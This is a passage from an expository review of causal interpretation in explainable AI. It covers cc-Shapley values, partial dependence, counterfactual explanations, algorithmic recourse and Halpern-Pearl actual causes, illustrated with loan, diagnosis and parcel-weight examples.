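where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. For a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if the patient ate 20 g of carbohydrate, and less than 4% if she ate 60 g, because the larger breakfast already explains the high reading. The conditional Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes. A reader could easily take this to mean that the breakfast is healthy.

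One remedy is to score each feature by its association with the outcome when considered alone. The breakfast then scores zero, as it should. But if the outcome is the exclusive or of two fair coin tosses, each toss also scores zero, even though the two together determine the outcome. Martin and Haufe reject the remedy because it misses such interactions.

They propose instead to keep the other features as context, but to set them rather than observe them. Here Y is the real outcome. The importance of feature j in the context of a group S is

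E[Y given Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y given do(S)],

and the cc-Shapley value (for "causal context") averages this over groups with the usual Shapley weights. Setting a collider removes the arrows into it, so its causes stay unrelated. If someone fixes the glucose reading at 125 by hand, the size of the breakfast gives no information about diabetes. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature scores zero if the causal graph contains no open path between it and the outcome.

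For the 3 kg parcel, the cc-Shapley values are −0.25 for the whole parcel and 0 for the box, so they no longer add up to −0.5, the difference between the prediction and the average. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a complete division of the prediction.

Martin and Haufe tested the method in three further settings. In simulated diabetes data, conditional Shapley values associated a high body mass index with a lower risk of diabetes, because body mass and diabetes both raise blood sugar. The cc-Shapley values reversed this association. They then generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features, used a standard causal discovery program to obtain the graphs, and examined how the weight on one feature changed when a second feature was added as context. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the weight a lot, while setting it hardly changed the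 weight. The third setting used real data on the concentrations of eight proteins, one of which was the outcome. The protein PKC had a slight positive association with the outcome by itself. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values remained slightly positive.

The simulations support the claim about colliders because their causal structure is known. The protein result is weaker evidence, since it mainly shows that cc-Shapley values stay closer to each feature's own association with the outcome, and Martin and Haufe regard that association as an incomplete measure of importance. The method also needs a causal graph without hidden common causes, and two newly fitted models for every feature and context.

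Even with the right graph, a cc-Shapley value does not measure a feature's effect on the outcome. In this example, the method assigns a nonzero score to the glucose reading, which is a consequence of diabetes. Martin and Haufe want this, because do-Shapley values, which are computed by setting all the features, would be zero for every feature in the example. Those zeros are correct for someone looking for a way to prevent diabetes, but a doctor making a diagnosis needs to know that glucose is informative.

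### Conditions for a conclusion about the outcome

Sceptics can accept that the step from prediction to outcome is sometimes valid. Zhao and Hastie set out conditions under which a partial dependence plot can be interpreted causally. *PDP and Causal Interpretation* summarises these as a model that closely approximates the real relationship, enough knowledge of the subject to check the back-door criterion, and a visualisation.

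The parcel network shows that an accurate model is not enough for a causal interpretation. Its partial dependence on the box weight is 3 − x₂, so the plot falls from 2 kg for the lighter box to 1 kg for the heavier one, although the contents average 1.5 kg in both. The network has no error, but the back-door criterion fails because the other input, the parcel's total weight, is an effect of the box weight. Zhao adds a condition called overlap, which requires data that combine each value of the plotted feature with the various values of the other features. Without such data, the model has to extrapolate.

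Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when a score identifies a direct cause of the outcome. They take features with values 0 and 1 and define the model intervention effect of feature i at one input as

P(y given Xᵢ = 1, X′ = x′) − P(y given Xᵢ = 0, X′ = x′),

where X′ is all the other features and the model supplies both probabilities. Averaging over the data gives the average model intervention effect, which is the difference between the two points of a partial dependence plot. They make three assumptions:

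- Faithfulness: the independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies.
- An exact fit: the model gives the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome, directly or indirectly.

Their first theorem also assumes that there are no unobserved variables. It states that the average effect is nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The proof that all other features have zero average effect is simple. Once the values of all the direct causes are known, no other feature, including an indirect cause, gives further information about the outcome, so a model with an exact fit does not respond to it.

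The theorem reliably shows that a feature with a nonzero effect is a direct cause, but not that a feature with a zero effect isn't one. A direct cause must make a difference for some values of the other features, but the differences can cancel in the average. Suppose a repayment holiday lowers the default rate from 70% to 50% for half of the borrowers and raises it from 30% to 50% for the other half. Its average effect is zero, although it directly affects every borrower's risk. Faithfulness does not rule out this case if repayment holidays are more common in one of the groups.

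### Hidden causes and false positives

The other theorems allow some direct causes of the outcome to be missing from the data. Cheng and colleagues call an observed variable an activator if it causes one of these missing variables, and a proxy if it is an effect of one. If the pneumonia records left out intensive care, asthma would be an activator, because it led to intensive care, which prevented deaths. Under the second theorem, direct causes, activators and proxies all have nonzero average effects, though cancellation could again produce exceptions.

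Cheng and colleagues count all of these as correct findings, because activators and proxies are substitutes for the hidden cause. Their paper begins with the example of ice cream sales, which rise and fall with the number of drownings without causing any. If the data include temperature and the other conditions hold, ice cream sales score zero. If the data omit temperature, ice cream sales become a proxy for it, and their nonzero score counts as correct under the theorem. Reducing ice cream sales would still not prevent any drownings, so a user who wants to change the outcome should treat proxies as errors.

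The third theorem describes the false positives that remain even by this generous count. In these cases, the feature either is a cause of a proxy or shares a hidden cause with one. Both cases have the structure of the parcel example, with a hidden cause in place of the contents. Cheng and colleagues' fourth theorem is that these features are independent of the outcome, so a statistical test can remove them.

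The third case involves inducing paths, and a test of independence does not remove it. Suppose that some borrowers receive a grant that increases their savings, that savings reduce default, and that unrecorded carefulness with money both increases savings and reduces default. Among people with equal savings, those who received a grant are on average less careful. A network that fits the data exactly will therefore give them a higher estimate of default, although the grant itself reduces default. The grant passes the test because it is associated with default, but its score has the wrong sign for its causal effect.

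### The experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorems on random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables, generating 10,000 records from each. The models were logistic regressions and random forests, not neural networks. Without hidden variables, agreement between direct causes and features with nonzero effects was 98% or 99% for logistic regression on the sparsest graphs, and about 93% in a denser setting. With up to six hidden variables that had activators or proxies, agreement ranged from 83.6% to 99%. In a separate count, inducing paths occurred between 2 and 10 times per 100 random graphs.

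The agreement figures are hard to interpret because the printed formula divides the number of features in either set by the number of direct causes, which can never give less than 100%. If Cheng and colleagues meant the number of features in both sets, the figures measure the share of direct causes that the method found. They attribute the decline with hidden variables to false positives, but false positives would not lower this share. The count of inducing paths is easier to interpret, but random graphs may not resemble the causal structure behind loan defaults.

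They also used two published networks of variables with known causal structure, which they call semi-synthetic data. One simulates car insurance claims. The direct causes of the car's repair cost are the damage, the car's value and theft. Splitting the variables into categories produced 80 features, and both models were 98.6% accurate. For logistic regression, categories of direct causes made up six of the top ten features when ranked by average effect, four when ranked by coefficient and four when ranked by a Shapley measure.

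This result is weaker than it looks. All six belonged to damage or theft and none to the car's value, whereas the list of coefficients included all three causes. "No accident" had an effect of 0.063, almost as large as theft's 0.065, though accident is not a direct cause and should have scored zero. In the random forest, a severe accident ranked fourth, with an effect of 0.173. On the other dataset, which models water treatment, logistic regression reached only 82.3% accuracy, and three of the top ten were categories of direct causes.

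Cheng and colleagues suggest using such differences to choose between models. An expert who already knows the direct causes can prefer the model whose scores agree with them. This is sensible, but it tests the model against known causes rather than using the model to discover them.

### Whether anyone can check the conditions

The condition that no feature is an effect of the outcome is often the easiest to check. A bank records income and savings before it grants a loan, so a later default cannot have caused them. Cheng and colleagues note that an analyst needs to know only how each feature is ordered relative to the outcome, not how the features affect each other. Biologists know that gene activity produces proteins, but often don't know which genes regulate which. The condition usually fails in diagnosis, because symptoms and test results are effects of the disease.

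An exact fit is much harder to establish. Accuracy on test data is not enough, since the two insurance models were equally accurate but gave different effects. Where overlap fails, no data can establish an exact fit. Faithfulness is also difficult to verify.

Hidden causes seem the most serious obstacle, but the kind matters. Cheng and colleagues think a causal interpretation is impossible if the outcome has a hidden direct cause with no observed activator or proxy. In their simulations, adding more such causes reduced accuracy from around 80% to around 65%, and agreement from 80–86% to 69–74%.

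"Impossible" is too strong. In the earlier example of borrowers, luck was a hidden direct cause of default, but a network that had learned the exact default rates still gave the correct effect of savings, five percentage points. A hidden cause that is independent of all the features makes their effects harder to estimate from a limited number of records, but it does not bias the estimates. Hidden common causes, such as carefulness with money, do bias them. Low accuracy does not show which kind of hidden cause is present, and either problem can exist even when accuracy is high.

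The conditions are most plausible where the outcome is a judgement based on the inputs. If people label photographs by looking at them, the pixels cause the labels, the labels don't affect the pixels, and few other causes of the labels need be unmeasured. Cheng and colleagues discuss image classification in these terms. If the network has learned the labellers' behaviour accurately, it is then reasonable to draw conclusions about how people label, but not about the objects in the photographs.

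A causal conclusion about an outcome in lending, crime or illness normally requires an experiment or a defensible causal graph. Sarpong and Commey write that users rarely state the necessary assumptions, and that the assumptions hold even more rarely. This is a judgement rather than a count, but it is believable because the assumptions are hard to check.

### Why a causal reading of the prediction survives

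Cheng and colleagues describe the model intervention effect as inherently associational because it comes from data and a model. That is true if the effect is meant to describe the real outcome, but the same number is also the effect of setting an input on the model's prediction.

Several of the same researchers had taken this second approach earlier. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defines the effect of a feature on the predicted outcome in an ideal experiment that sets every feature to a chosen value. The prediction comes last in the causal graph, so no feature can be an effect of it. This approach also doesn't require an exact fit, because the network's output is the quantity of interest rather than an estimate of something else.

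The parcel network makes it possible to compare three actions:

| Action | Change in the estimate | Change in the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a box weight that is 1 kg too high | −1 kg | 0 |
| Move the contents to a box 1 kg heavier and enter both new weights | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 kg to the contents and enter the new total | +1 kg | +1 kg |

The first row shows the effect of setting an input, and the second shows the total effect of changing a real feature. A sceptic can accept both as causal claims about the estimate. It would be a mistake, though, to use the −1 kg in the first row to predict how a heavier box would affect the contents.

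## Whether counterfactual explanations state causes

Wachter and colleagues word every counterfactual explanation the same way: the network returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those values alone had been different in a stated way, it would have returned score p′. Anyone with access to the network can check the comparison by running it on both sets of values. The word "because" adds a causal claim, which follows only if such a comparison is enough for causation.

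The template comes from the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to "If q were false, S would not believe p". In their example, S trusts someone for being a Capricorn. S would lose that trust on learning that the person was born in another month, although birth dates do not make people trustworthy. The statement describes S's belief, so we can make it without knowing whether q is causally related to p. In the loan case, the network takes the place of S.

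To find a changed input x′, a program minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures distance from the actual input x. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises large changes. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. Nothing in the formula depends on whether income affects savings, which is why the method needs no causal model of the world.

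A counterfactual explanation makes a causal claim about the network. For an applicant who earned £30,000 and was refused a loan, the claim might be that changing only the income entry to £45,000 would get the loan approved. In a deterministic network, this is either true or false, with no probability involved. It does not imply that raising her actual salary to £45,000 would get her the loan, since her other circumstances might change too, or that the raise would make her more likely to repay. It also does not cover an entry of £50,000, since the network's output can rise and then fall as the income entry increases.

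Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the variables as independent, and defend this partly on the grounds that people can use an explanation to look for mistakes in their records. If a clerk typed £30,000 instead of £45,000, correcting that one field is the right intervention. They add that a lender or hospital would find it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and then explain it to the public. But they also want explanations to show people how to get a better decision in future, and for that purpose the relations between a person's real features matter.

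The word "counterfactual" can obscure this difference because researchers use it for two kinds of search. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. In causal inference, researchers choose the "if" part, such as taking a drug, and estimate the "then" part, such as the patient's recovery. They can usually estimate only group averages. Someone explaining a network starts from the "then" part, such as an approval, and searches for an "if" part that produces it for one individual.

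Shmueli and colleagues call the relationship causal in the first case and correlational in the second, but they also write that counterfactual explanations describe what causes the model to make a prediction. These descriptions are compatible because, in the second case, the feature causes the model's prediction but is only correlated with the real outcome.

### Acting on an explanation

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show what can go wrong when an applicant treats a changed input as advice. A bank approves a loan if

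salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

Suppose a bank approves applicants whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. It refuses an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, because her total is $200,000. To be approved, she would need either a salary of $100,000 with the same savings or savings of $30,000 with the same salary.

Now suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary:

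savings = 0.3 × salary + U.

Her present figures imply that U, the part of her savings that does not depend on salary, is $2,500. Each additional dollar of salary adds one dollar to the total directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 dollars through savings. She is $25,000 short, so a rise of 25,000/2.5 = $10,000 is enough:

| | Salary | Savings | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Refusal |
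| Change the salary entry only | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 | Approval |
| Change the savings entry only | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | Approval |
| Earn $85,000 | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Approval |
| Earn $100,000 | $100,000 | $32,500 | $262,500 | Approval |

Both answers are correct, but $100,000 is about the salary entry and $85,000 is about the applicant's actual salary. The $100,000 figure would describe her real situation only if she earned that much and spent the extra $7,500 she would otherwise have saved. An applicant who aims for $100,000 will seek a 33% raise when about 13% would be enough.

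In this example the mistake wastes only her effort, but it can also lose her the loan. The applicant who needs to earn £45,000 may have to change employers, and the network might then reject her application because she is new in her job. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example from farming. If a model predicts a better rice harvest at a higher altitude with everything else unchanged, moving the paddy uphill may not help, because the air gets about 1°C colder for every 100 metres climbed.

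They prove that changing only the features named in the explanation will in general produce the recommended input if, and only if, none of those features affects any other feature. Savings meet this condition in the loan example, so $30,000 is the right figure for both the entry and the applicant. Salary does not meet it. When the condition fails, an applicant may still be approved, as the last row of the table shows, but the explanation no longer guarantees approval.

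Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching over actions instead of inputs. The program looks for the least demanding set of interventions on the person's real features that would lead the network to approve the result, accounting for how the other features would respond. This requires the full structural equations of the real features, with no hidden common causes. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, point out that the true equations are rarely known, which limits the proposal for now.

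The equations also have to be right for this applicant. If she saved only 10% of any raise, each additional dollar of salary would add 1.5 to her total. Earning $85,000 would bring her to $215,000, and the bank would refuse her again. The simpler advice to earn $100,000 would work at any savings rate, as long as she kept her existing savings. An explanation that ignores causal relations can therefore be safer than one that uses a mistaken causal model, although neither is safe in every case.

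### Which variables to hold fixed

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, traces the two salary figures to an ambiguity in the counterfactual. "If her salary had been different" can mean that every other variable keeps its actual value, which gives $100,000. It can also mean that nobody interferes with the other variables, so they respond as usual, which gives $85,000. Intermediate readings hold some variables fixed and let the rest respond.

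Beckers adds to the second reading that a complete explanation should also list the variables that must be left alone. Otherwise, an applicant who hears that a salary of $85,000 is enough may conclude that her savings don't matter and spend some of them, and the bank will then refuse her. In this case, earning $75,000 rather than at least $85,000 explains the original refusal, given the $2,500 she started with, provided that nobody interferes with the way her savings follow her salary. Holding her savings at $25,000 while her salary rises doesn't count as leaving them alone, because it is itself an intervention.

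The same problem affects explanations of approvals. Suppose a successful applicant earns $50,000, started with a deposit of $25,000, and now has savings of $40,000 and a total of $250,000. If the bank tells her that her salary and deposit are sufficient, and she then spends $20,000, her total falls to $150,000. By contrast, savings of $45,000 are sufficient at any salary, so an applicant can rely on that figure whatever else she does.

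In another variation, only people with savings above $1 million rent a safety deposit box at the bank, and all of them get loans. A network trained on the bank's records might learn to predict approval for anyone with a box. Beckers calls it absurd to advise an applicant to rent one. Beckers is right if the network only predicts decisions that the bank makes by the salary and savings rule, because renting a box would change the prediction but not the decision. If the network makes the decisions, renting a box would get the applicant a loan, even if that is a bad policy for the bank.

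Beckers also proves that all the readings of a counterfactual explanation coincide under a condition called Independence, which requires that no input variable be a direct cause of another. Holding the other inputs fixed then has the same effect as leaving them alone. The entries in an ordinary network's input always satisfy Independence, so Wachter and colleagues can explain the network without a causal model. Advising the applicant does require one, because people's real features rarely satisfy the condition.

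### Many answers and the measure of distance

Even for the network alone, the refusal in the loan example has many counterfactual explanations. Any increase of a in the salary entry and b in the savings entry will do if a + 5b = $25,000. The "nearest" solution depends on how the bank measures distance:

- If distance is the sum of the changes in dollars, the answer is to add $5,000 to savings.
- If it is the sum of the squared changes, the answer is to add about $962 to salary and $4,808 to savings.
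- If each change is first divided by how widely that feature varies among applicants, the answer is to change savings alone, unless salaries vary more than five times as widely as savings. In that case the answer is to add $25,000 to salary.

The counterfactual explanation given to the applicant may mention her salary or her savings, depending on a choice unrelated to how the network works. All of these counterfactuals are still true, and they don't contradict each other, because each describes the effect of a different intervention. But it would be a mistake to treat the nearest one as the reason for the refusal.

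Wachter and colleagues found large differences of this kind in a real dataset. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one white student with a below-average prediction, they obtained these answers:

| Measure of distance | Grade average | Exam score |
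|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible on the usual four-point scale. The first measure gave this result because grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a very large change in them counts as small. Wachter and colleagues recommend the last measure as a starting point because its counterfactuals tend to change only a few features. But no measure is correct for every purpose. Baron's *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023) cites psychological research in which people did not necessarily find the smallest change the most useful and tended to focus on typical cases.

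For the two black students in the sample, the counterfactual explanations under all three distance measures included changing their race to white. This is good evidence that the network used race. If it had ignored race, keeping the original value would have given the same output at a smaller distance, so an accurate search would not have changed race. But an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignored it, as Wachter and colleagues warn. The explanations for the white students left race unchanged, although the same network made their predictions.

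### Answers that hold whatever else changes

Distance is not the only thing that distinguishes one counterfactual explanation from another. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties that one might want from a method of producing them, and prove that seven combinations of these properties are impossible. The properties also separate five families of methods. Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the weather and the friend's favourite activity:

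| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

The classifier chooses the cinema when the day is freezing and the friend likes reading. Changing the activity to skiing would change the decision, but only if the weather stays freezing, because on a mild day the classifier would still choose the cinema. Changing the weather to hot would change the decision whatever the friend liked. Amgoud and Cooper call skiing a "credulous" reason against the cinema and hot weather a "sceptical" one. In the loan example, savings of $30,000 are a credulous reason against refusal, because they are enough only if the salary entry stays at $75,000 or more. Savings of $45,000 are a sceptical reason.

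Other families of explanations identify values in the present input whose absence would change the decision. For example, hot weather is such a value if any other weather would rule out going to the beach. Amgoud and Cooper think these reasons, when they exist, suit people better because one short statement covers many possible changes. They infer this from earlier findings that people prefer short explanations.

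Every method that minimises a distance, including that of Wachter and colleagues, provably belongs to the credulous family. Such a method can always find an answer, but the answer may depend on everything else in the input staying the same. No method can always return an answer, use only new values, and guarantee a different decision whatever happens to the other features. With exclusive or, for example, changing either input alone at (0, 0) reverses the output, but changing both does not, so neither change is guaranteed to work. A bank whose network has interactions like this one cannot give every refused applicant a target that will work regardless of changes in her other circumstances.

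### How much a changed input explains

White and d'Avila Garcez argue that people learn very little about a network from even a correct counterfactual explanation. In their example, a bank's system rejects Mr Jones, a graduate with an income of $32,000, but would have approved him at $35,000. He cannot tell from this whether the system responds gradually to income or has a threshold at exactly $35,000. He also cannot tell whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had enrolled on an MBA. They add that physicists would not accept a list of such instances in place of the governing equation.

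White and d'Avila Garcez take their standard from Woodward, who defines an explanation of why Y has the value y as requiring a generalisation relating changes in X to changes in Y, the actual value of X, and at least one intervention on X for which the generalisation correctly gives a different value of Y. They take the generalisation to be an equation that includes all the direct causes of Y. A counterfactual explanation has no such equation, so they call it at best a shallow causal explanation.

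A defender could answer that "refusal at $32,000, approval at $35,000, with the other entries unchanged" is a very narrow generalisation. It is true and correctly describes one intervention, which seems enough to make the explanation causal. But it does not seem enough to answer White and d'Avila Garcez, who object mainly that the explanation can be used to answer so few questions. For example, an applicant could not use it to work out whether the bank would approve an income of $34,000.

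White and d'Avila Garcez recommend giving people both the changed inputs and an equation, and describe a program, CLEAR, that does this. Like LIME, CLEAR fits an equation to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input. It also finds changed inputs that cross the decision boundary and reports how well the equation predicts the network's output for them. In one example, a neural network gave a person a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000. Changing the marital status entry to "married" raised this to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61. The equation covers many more changes than a single changed input does, but it only approximates the network's output, which the changed input shows exactly. The equation may also be too complicated for a bank's customers, and they suggest offering different users different levels of detail.

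Baron applies the same theory of causation and reaches a more favourable conclusion. Baron asks which inputs caused the network to give one output rather than another. An explanation can identify some of these causes without identifying all of them. Not every true counterfactual is causal. For example, if someone had not written the letter "a", she would not have written the word "party", but writing the letter doesn't seem to cause writing the word. Baron therefore tests counterfactual explanations against Woodward's definition of a direct cause: X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while the other variables in the set stay fixed.

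An explanation that changes one input passes this test without further argument. When an explanation changes several inputs together, Baron treats them as one variable with several components, and intervening on that variable changes the output. Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations always give some true causal information about the network, and describes each input in the group as part of a cause.

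This conclusion also requires that no smaller group of the same changes would have been enough to change the output. Suppose an explanation changes an applicant's income and also her shoe size, which the network ignores. The pair passes the test because income alone changes the output, so without this requirement shoe size would count as part of a cause. Beckers includes a requirement of this kind in the definition of counterfactual dependence. An exact search for the nearest input normally satisfies it too, since undoing an unnecessary change reduces the distance, but a search that stops early may not.

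According to Baron, counterfactual explanations are not guaranteed to list every cause of a decision. If changing either of two inputs would reverse the decision, a method that returns only the smaller change will omit the other cause. A dishonest bank could exploit this by choosing a distance measure that counts any change of race as very large. The explanations would then mention income, savings or debt whenever changing one of these could reverse the decision, even if changing race alone would also have reversed it. An applicant would have true information about the causes of the decision, but not the information she needs to challenge it.

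Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. One contains every input that was a cause, alone or in combination, and helps them decide whether to contest the decision. The other contains changes they could realistically make. The applicant who suspects discrimination would find an answer in the list of causes, but the list would not satisfy White and d'Avila Garcez, because it doesn't show how strongly or in what way the output responds to each cause.

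Compiling this list would also take a lot of computation, because it requires testing combinations of inputs as well as single ones. As with exact Shapley values, the number of combinations doubles with every additional input, and here each combination also has many possible values. Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible. The list would also need the condition about smaller groups. Without it, every input that the network ignores would appear as part of some cause, because it can always be combined with an input that matters.

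## Identifying the actual causes of a single prediction

The most natural way to decide whether something caused a result is to ask whether the result would have been different without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. Because this test applies to one thing at a time, Baron's list of causes had to cover combinations of inputs.

Suppose a bank's program refuses anyone who has missed a payment (x₁ = 1) or gone overdrawn (x₂ = 1), so that f = x₁ OR x₂, where an output of 1 means refusal. One applicant has done both. The program would still have refused her if she had done only one, so neither the missed payment nor the overdraft passes the but-for test, although nothing else could have caused the refusal. Such a result is overdetermined, meaning that each of several factors would have been enough to produce it alone.

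Other explanation methods don't settle the matter. The smallest counterfactual changes both entries, so she can correctly infer that clearing only one would not help, but not whether each was a cause. With an all-zero baseline, whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. The features get the same scores for f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 1 only if both are present. She therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the bank needed both faults to refuse her or only one.

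### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that allows for such cases. It has three versions, which *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) calls original, updated and modified. In the modified version, as Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, state it, X = x is an actual cause of a result in a particular case if it meets these conditions:

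- AC1: X = x and the result both occurred.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the result.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC2.

Here X can be one variable or several. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

The missed payment meets AC1 but fails AC2, because changing x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 1 whether or not we hold x₂ at its actual value. The overdraft fails AC2 in the same way. Changing both gives 0, so the pair meets AC2, and it meets AC3 because neither feature meets AC2 alone. The pair is therefore the actual cause, and each feature is part of it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this version of the definition.

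The two earlier versions let W take values that it did not actually have, within limits. If we set x₂ to 0 as a contingency, the output depends on x₁, and the same is true with the features swapped, so each feature is a cause by itself. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* proves more generally that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two.

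In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) propose a rival account that averages over all possible states of the other variables instead of choosing one contingency, and allows each result only one actual cause. This gives a third answer for OR: the cause is either x₁ or x₂ but not both, and nothing determines which.

| | x₁ AND x₂ at (1, 1) | x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
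| But-for test | Each feature | Neither |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Each feature | The pair |
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | Each feature | Each feature |
| Albantakis and colleagues | The pair | One or the other |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, both faults were involved in the refusal, and the versions differ mainly in what they call a cause. For the applicant, any of them seems better than an answer that leaves out one fault arbitrarily. But Albantakis and colleagues fairly object that researchers have repaired these definitions one counterexample at a time, by checking them against intuition, and people have few intuitions about what goes on in a neural network. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* concedes that nobody can show a definition to be the right one, only that it is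 useful.

### Why some variables are held fixed

Holding x₂ fixed made no difference above because the two inputs do not affect each other. For a network's inputs, the modified definition picks out every group whose joint change alters the output, provided that changing only part of the group would not alter it. These are the groups that Baron's list should contain.

The set W matters when one variable affects another. In a standard example of what philosophers call preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle would not have broken without her throw. Her throw is therefore an actual cause, and his is not.

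A network can have the same structure. Let

H₁ = x₁

H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Y = H₁ + H₂.

For inputs of 0 or 1, this network computes OR. At (1, 1), x₁ cancels x₂ in the input to the second hidden unit, so H₂ is 0, while H₁ is 1. If we set x₁ to 0 and hold H₂ at 0, the output drops to 0, so x₁ = 1 is an actual cause by itself. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, whichever units we hold.

### From causes to explanations

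An actual cause belongs to one case. Halpern's definition of explanation, from 2016, also asks what would guarantee the result in other cases. It is relative to a set K of cases that someone regards as possible. Chockler and Halpern give its conditions, under which X = x explains a result if:

- in every case in K where X = x and the result both occur, at least one feature in X is part of an actual cause of the result (necessity)
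- setting X = x would produce the result in every case in K (sufficiency)
- no smaller part of X meets these two conditions
- X = x and the result occur together in at least one case in K.

With OR, the missed payment alone explains the refusal, because it guarantees refusal whatever the overdraft entry is and is always at least part of an actual cause. The overdraft alone is a second explanation. With AND, neither feature alone guarantees the output, so only the pair explains it. Under the modified definition, OR therefore has a joint cause and two single-feature explanations, while AND has two single-feature causes and a joint explanation.

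The choice of K can change what counts as an explanation. If everyone under consideration has gone overdrawn, a missed payment alone explains an AND-type refusal. Since few explanations hold without exception, Halpern also defines partial explanations with a goodness (α, β). Here α is the probability that the necessity condition holds when X = x and the result occur, and β is the probability that setting X = x produces the result.

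Mothilal and colleagues applied this definition to feature attributions and counterfactual explanations in 2021. Chockler and Halpern show that Mothilal and colleagues changed the necessity condition, requiring the explanation to contain a whole actual cause rather than part of one. Suppose three people can each vote for a candidate, and one vote is enough to win. If all three vote for the candidate, the only actual cause of the victory is the three votes combined. One person's vote is therefore an explanation under Halpern's definition, but the changed definition requires all three. Similarly, a classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Each pair of features is a reasonable explanation, but only the three pairs together meet the changed definition.

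Chockler and Halpern also prove that any minimal sufficient set meets the necessity condition if the features do not affect each other, can occur in any combination and include every direct cause of the output, and if some combination would change the output. Under the usual assumptions about pixels, there is therefore no need to check necessity separately.

The shortcut fails when features depend on each other. In a simplified form of one of the paper's examples, x₁ copies x₂ and the output is x₁ OR x₂. At (1, 1), x₁ = 1 still guarantees an output of 1. But changing x₂ also changes x₁, so x₂ = 1 is an actual cause by itself and x₁ = 1 is not part of any actual cause.

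### Explaining an absence or a rare event

When a program that reads brain scans reports "no tumour", it is harder to identify the pixels responsible than when it reports a tumour. Chockler and Halpern argue that the same definition applies to both cases. Some set of pixels must make "no tumour" very likely whatever the rest of the scan shows, and changing some of those pixels, perhaps along with others, must change the output to "tumour".

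When an event is rare, too little can count as an explanation of its absence. Hardly anyone has a brain tumour, so for almost any pixel value, nearly every scan with that value is labelled "no tumour". A single pixel could then count as an explanation with high α and β, provided that its value would have been different in some scan with a tumour. Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. If doctors know the smallest possible size of a tumour, a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that would also suffice.

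This approach leaves the definition unchanged but makes the answer depend heavily on the choice of patients and thresholds. It is also supported only by argument, not by an experiment. Chockler and Halpern report that no existing explanation tool for image classifiers can explain absences. Because exact calculation is intractable, the tools rank pixels and add them one by one, but there is no obvious way to rank pixels for "no tumour", since a tumour could be anywhere.

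### Computing causes when features affect each other

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* presents an algorithm, CausEx-BaB, that finds every actual cause of a prediction under the modified definition. The user supplies a causal model of the real features, and every feature must be true or false.

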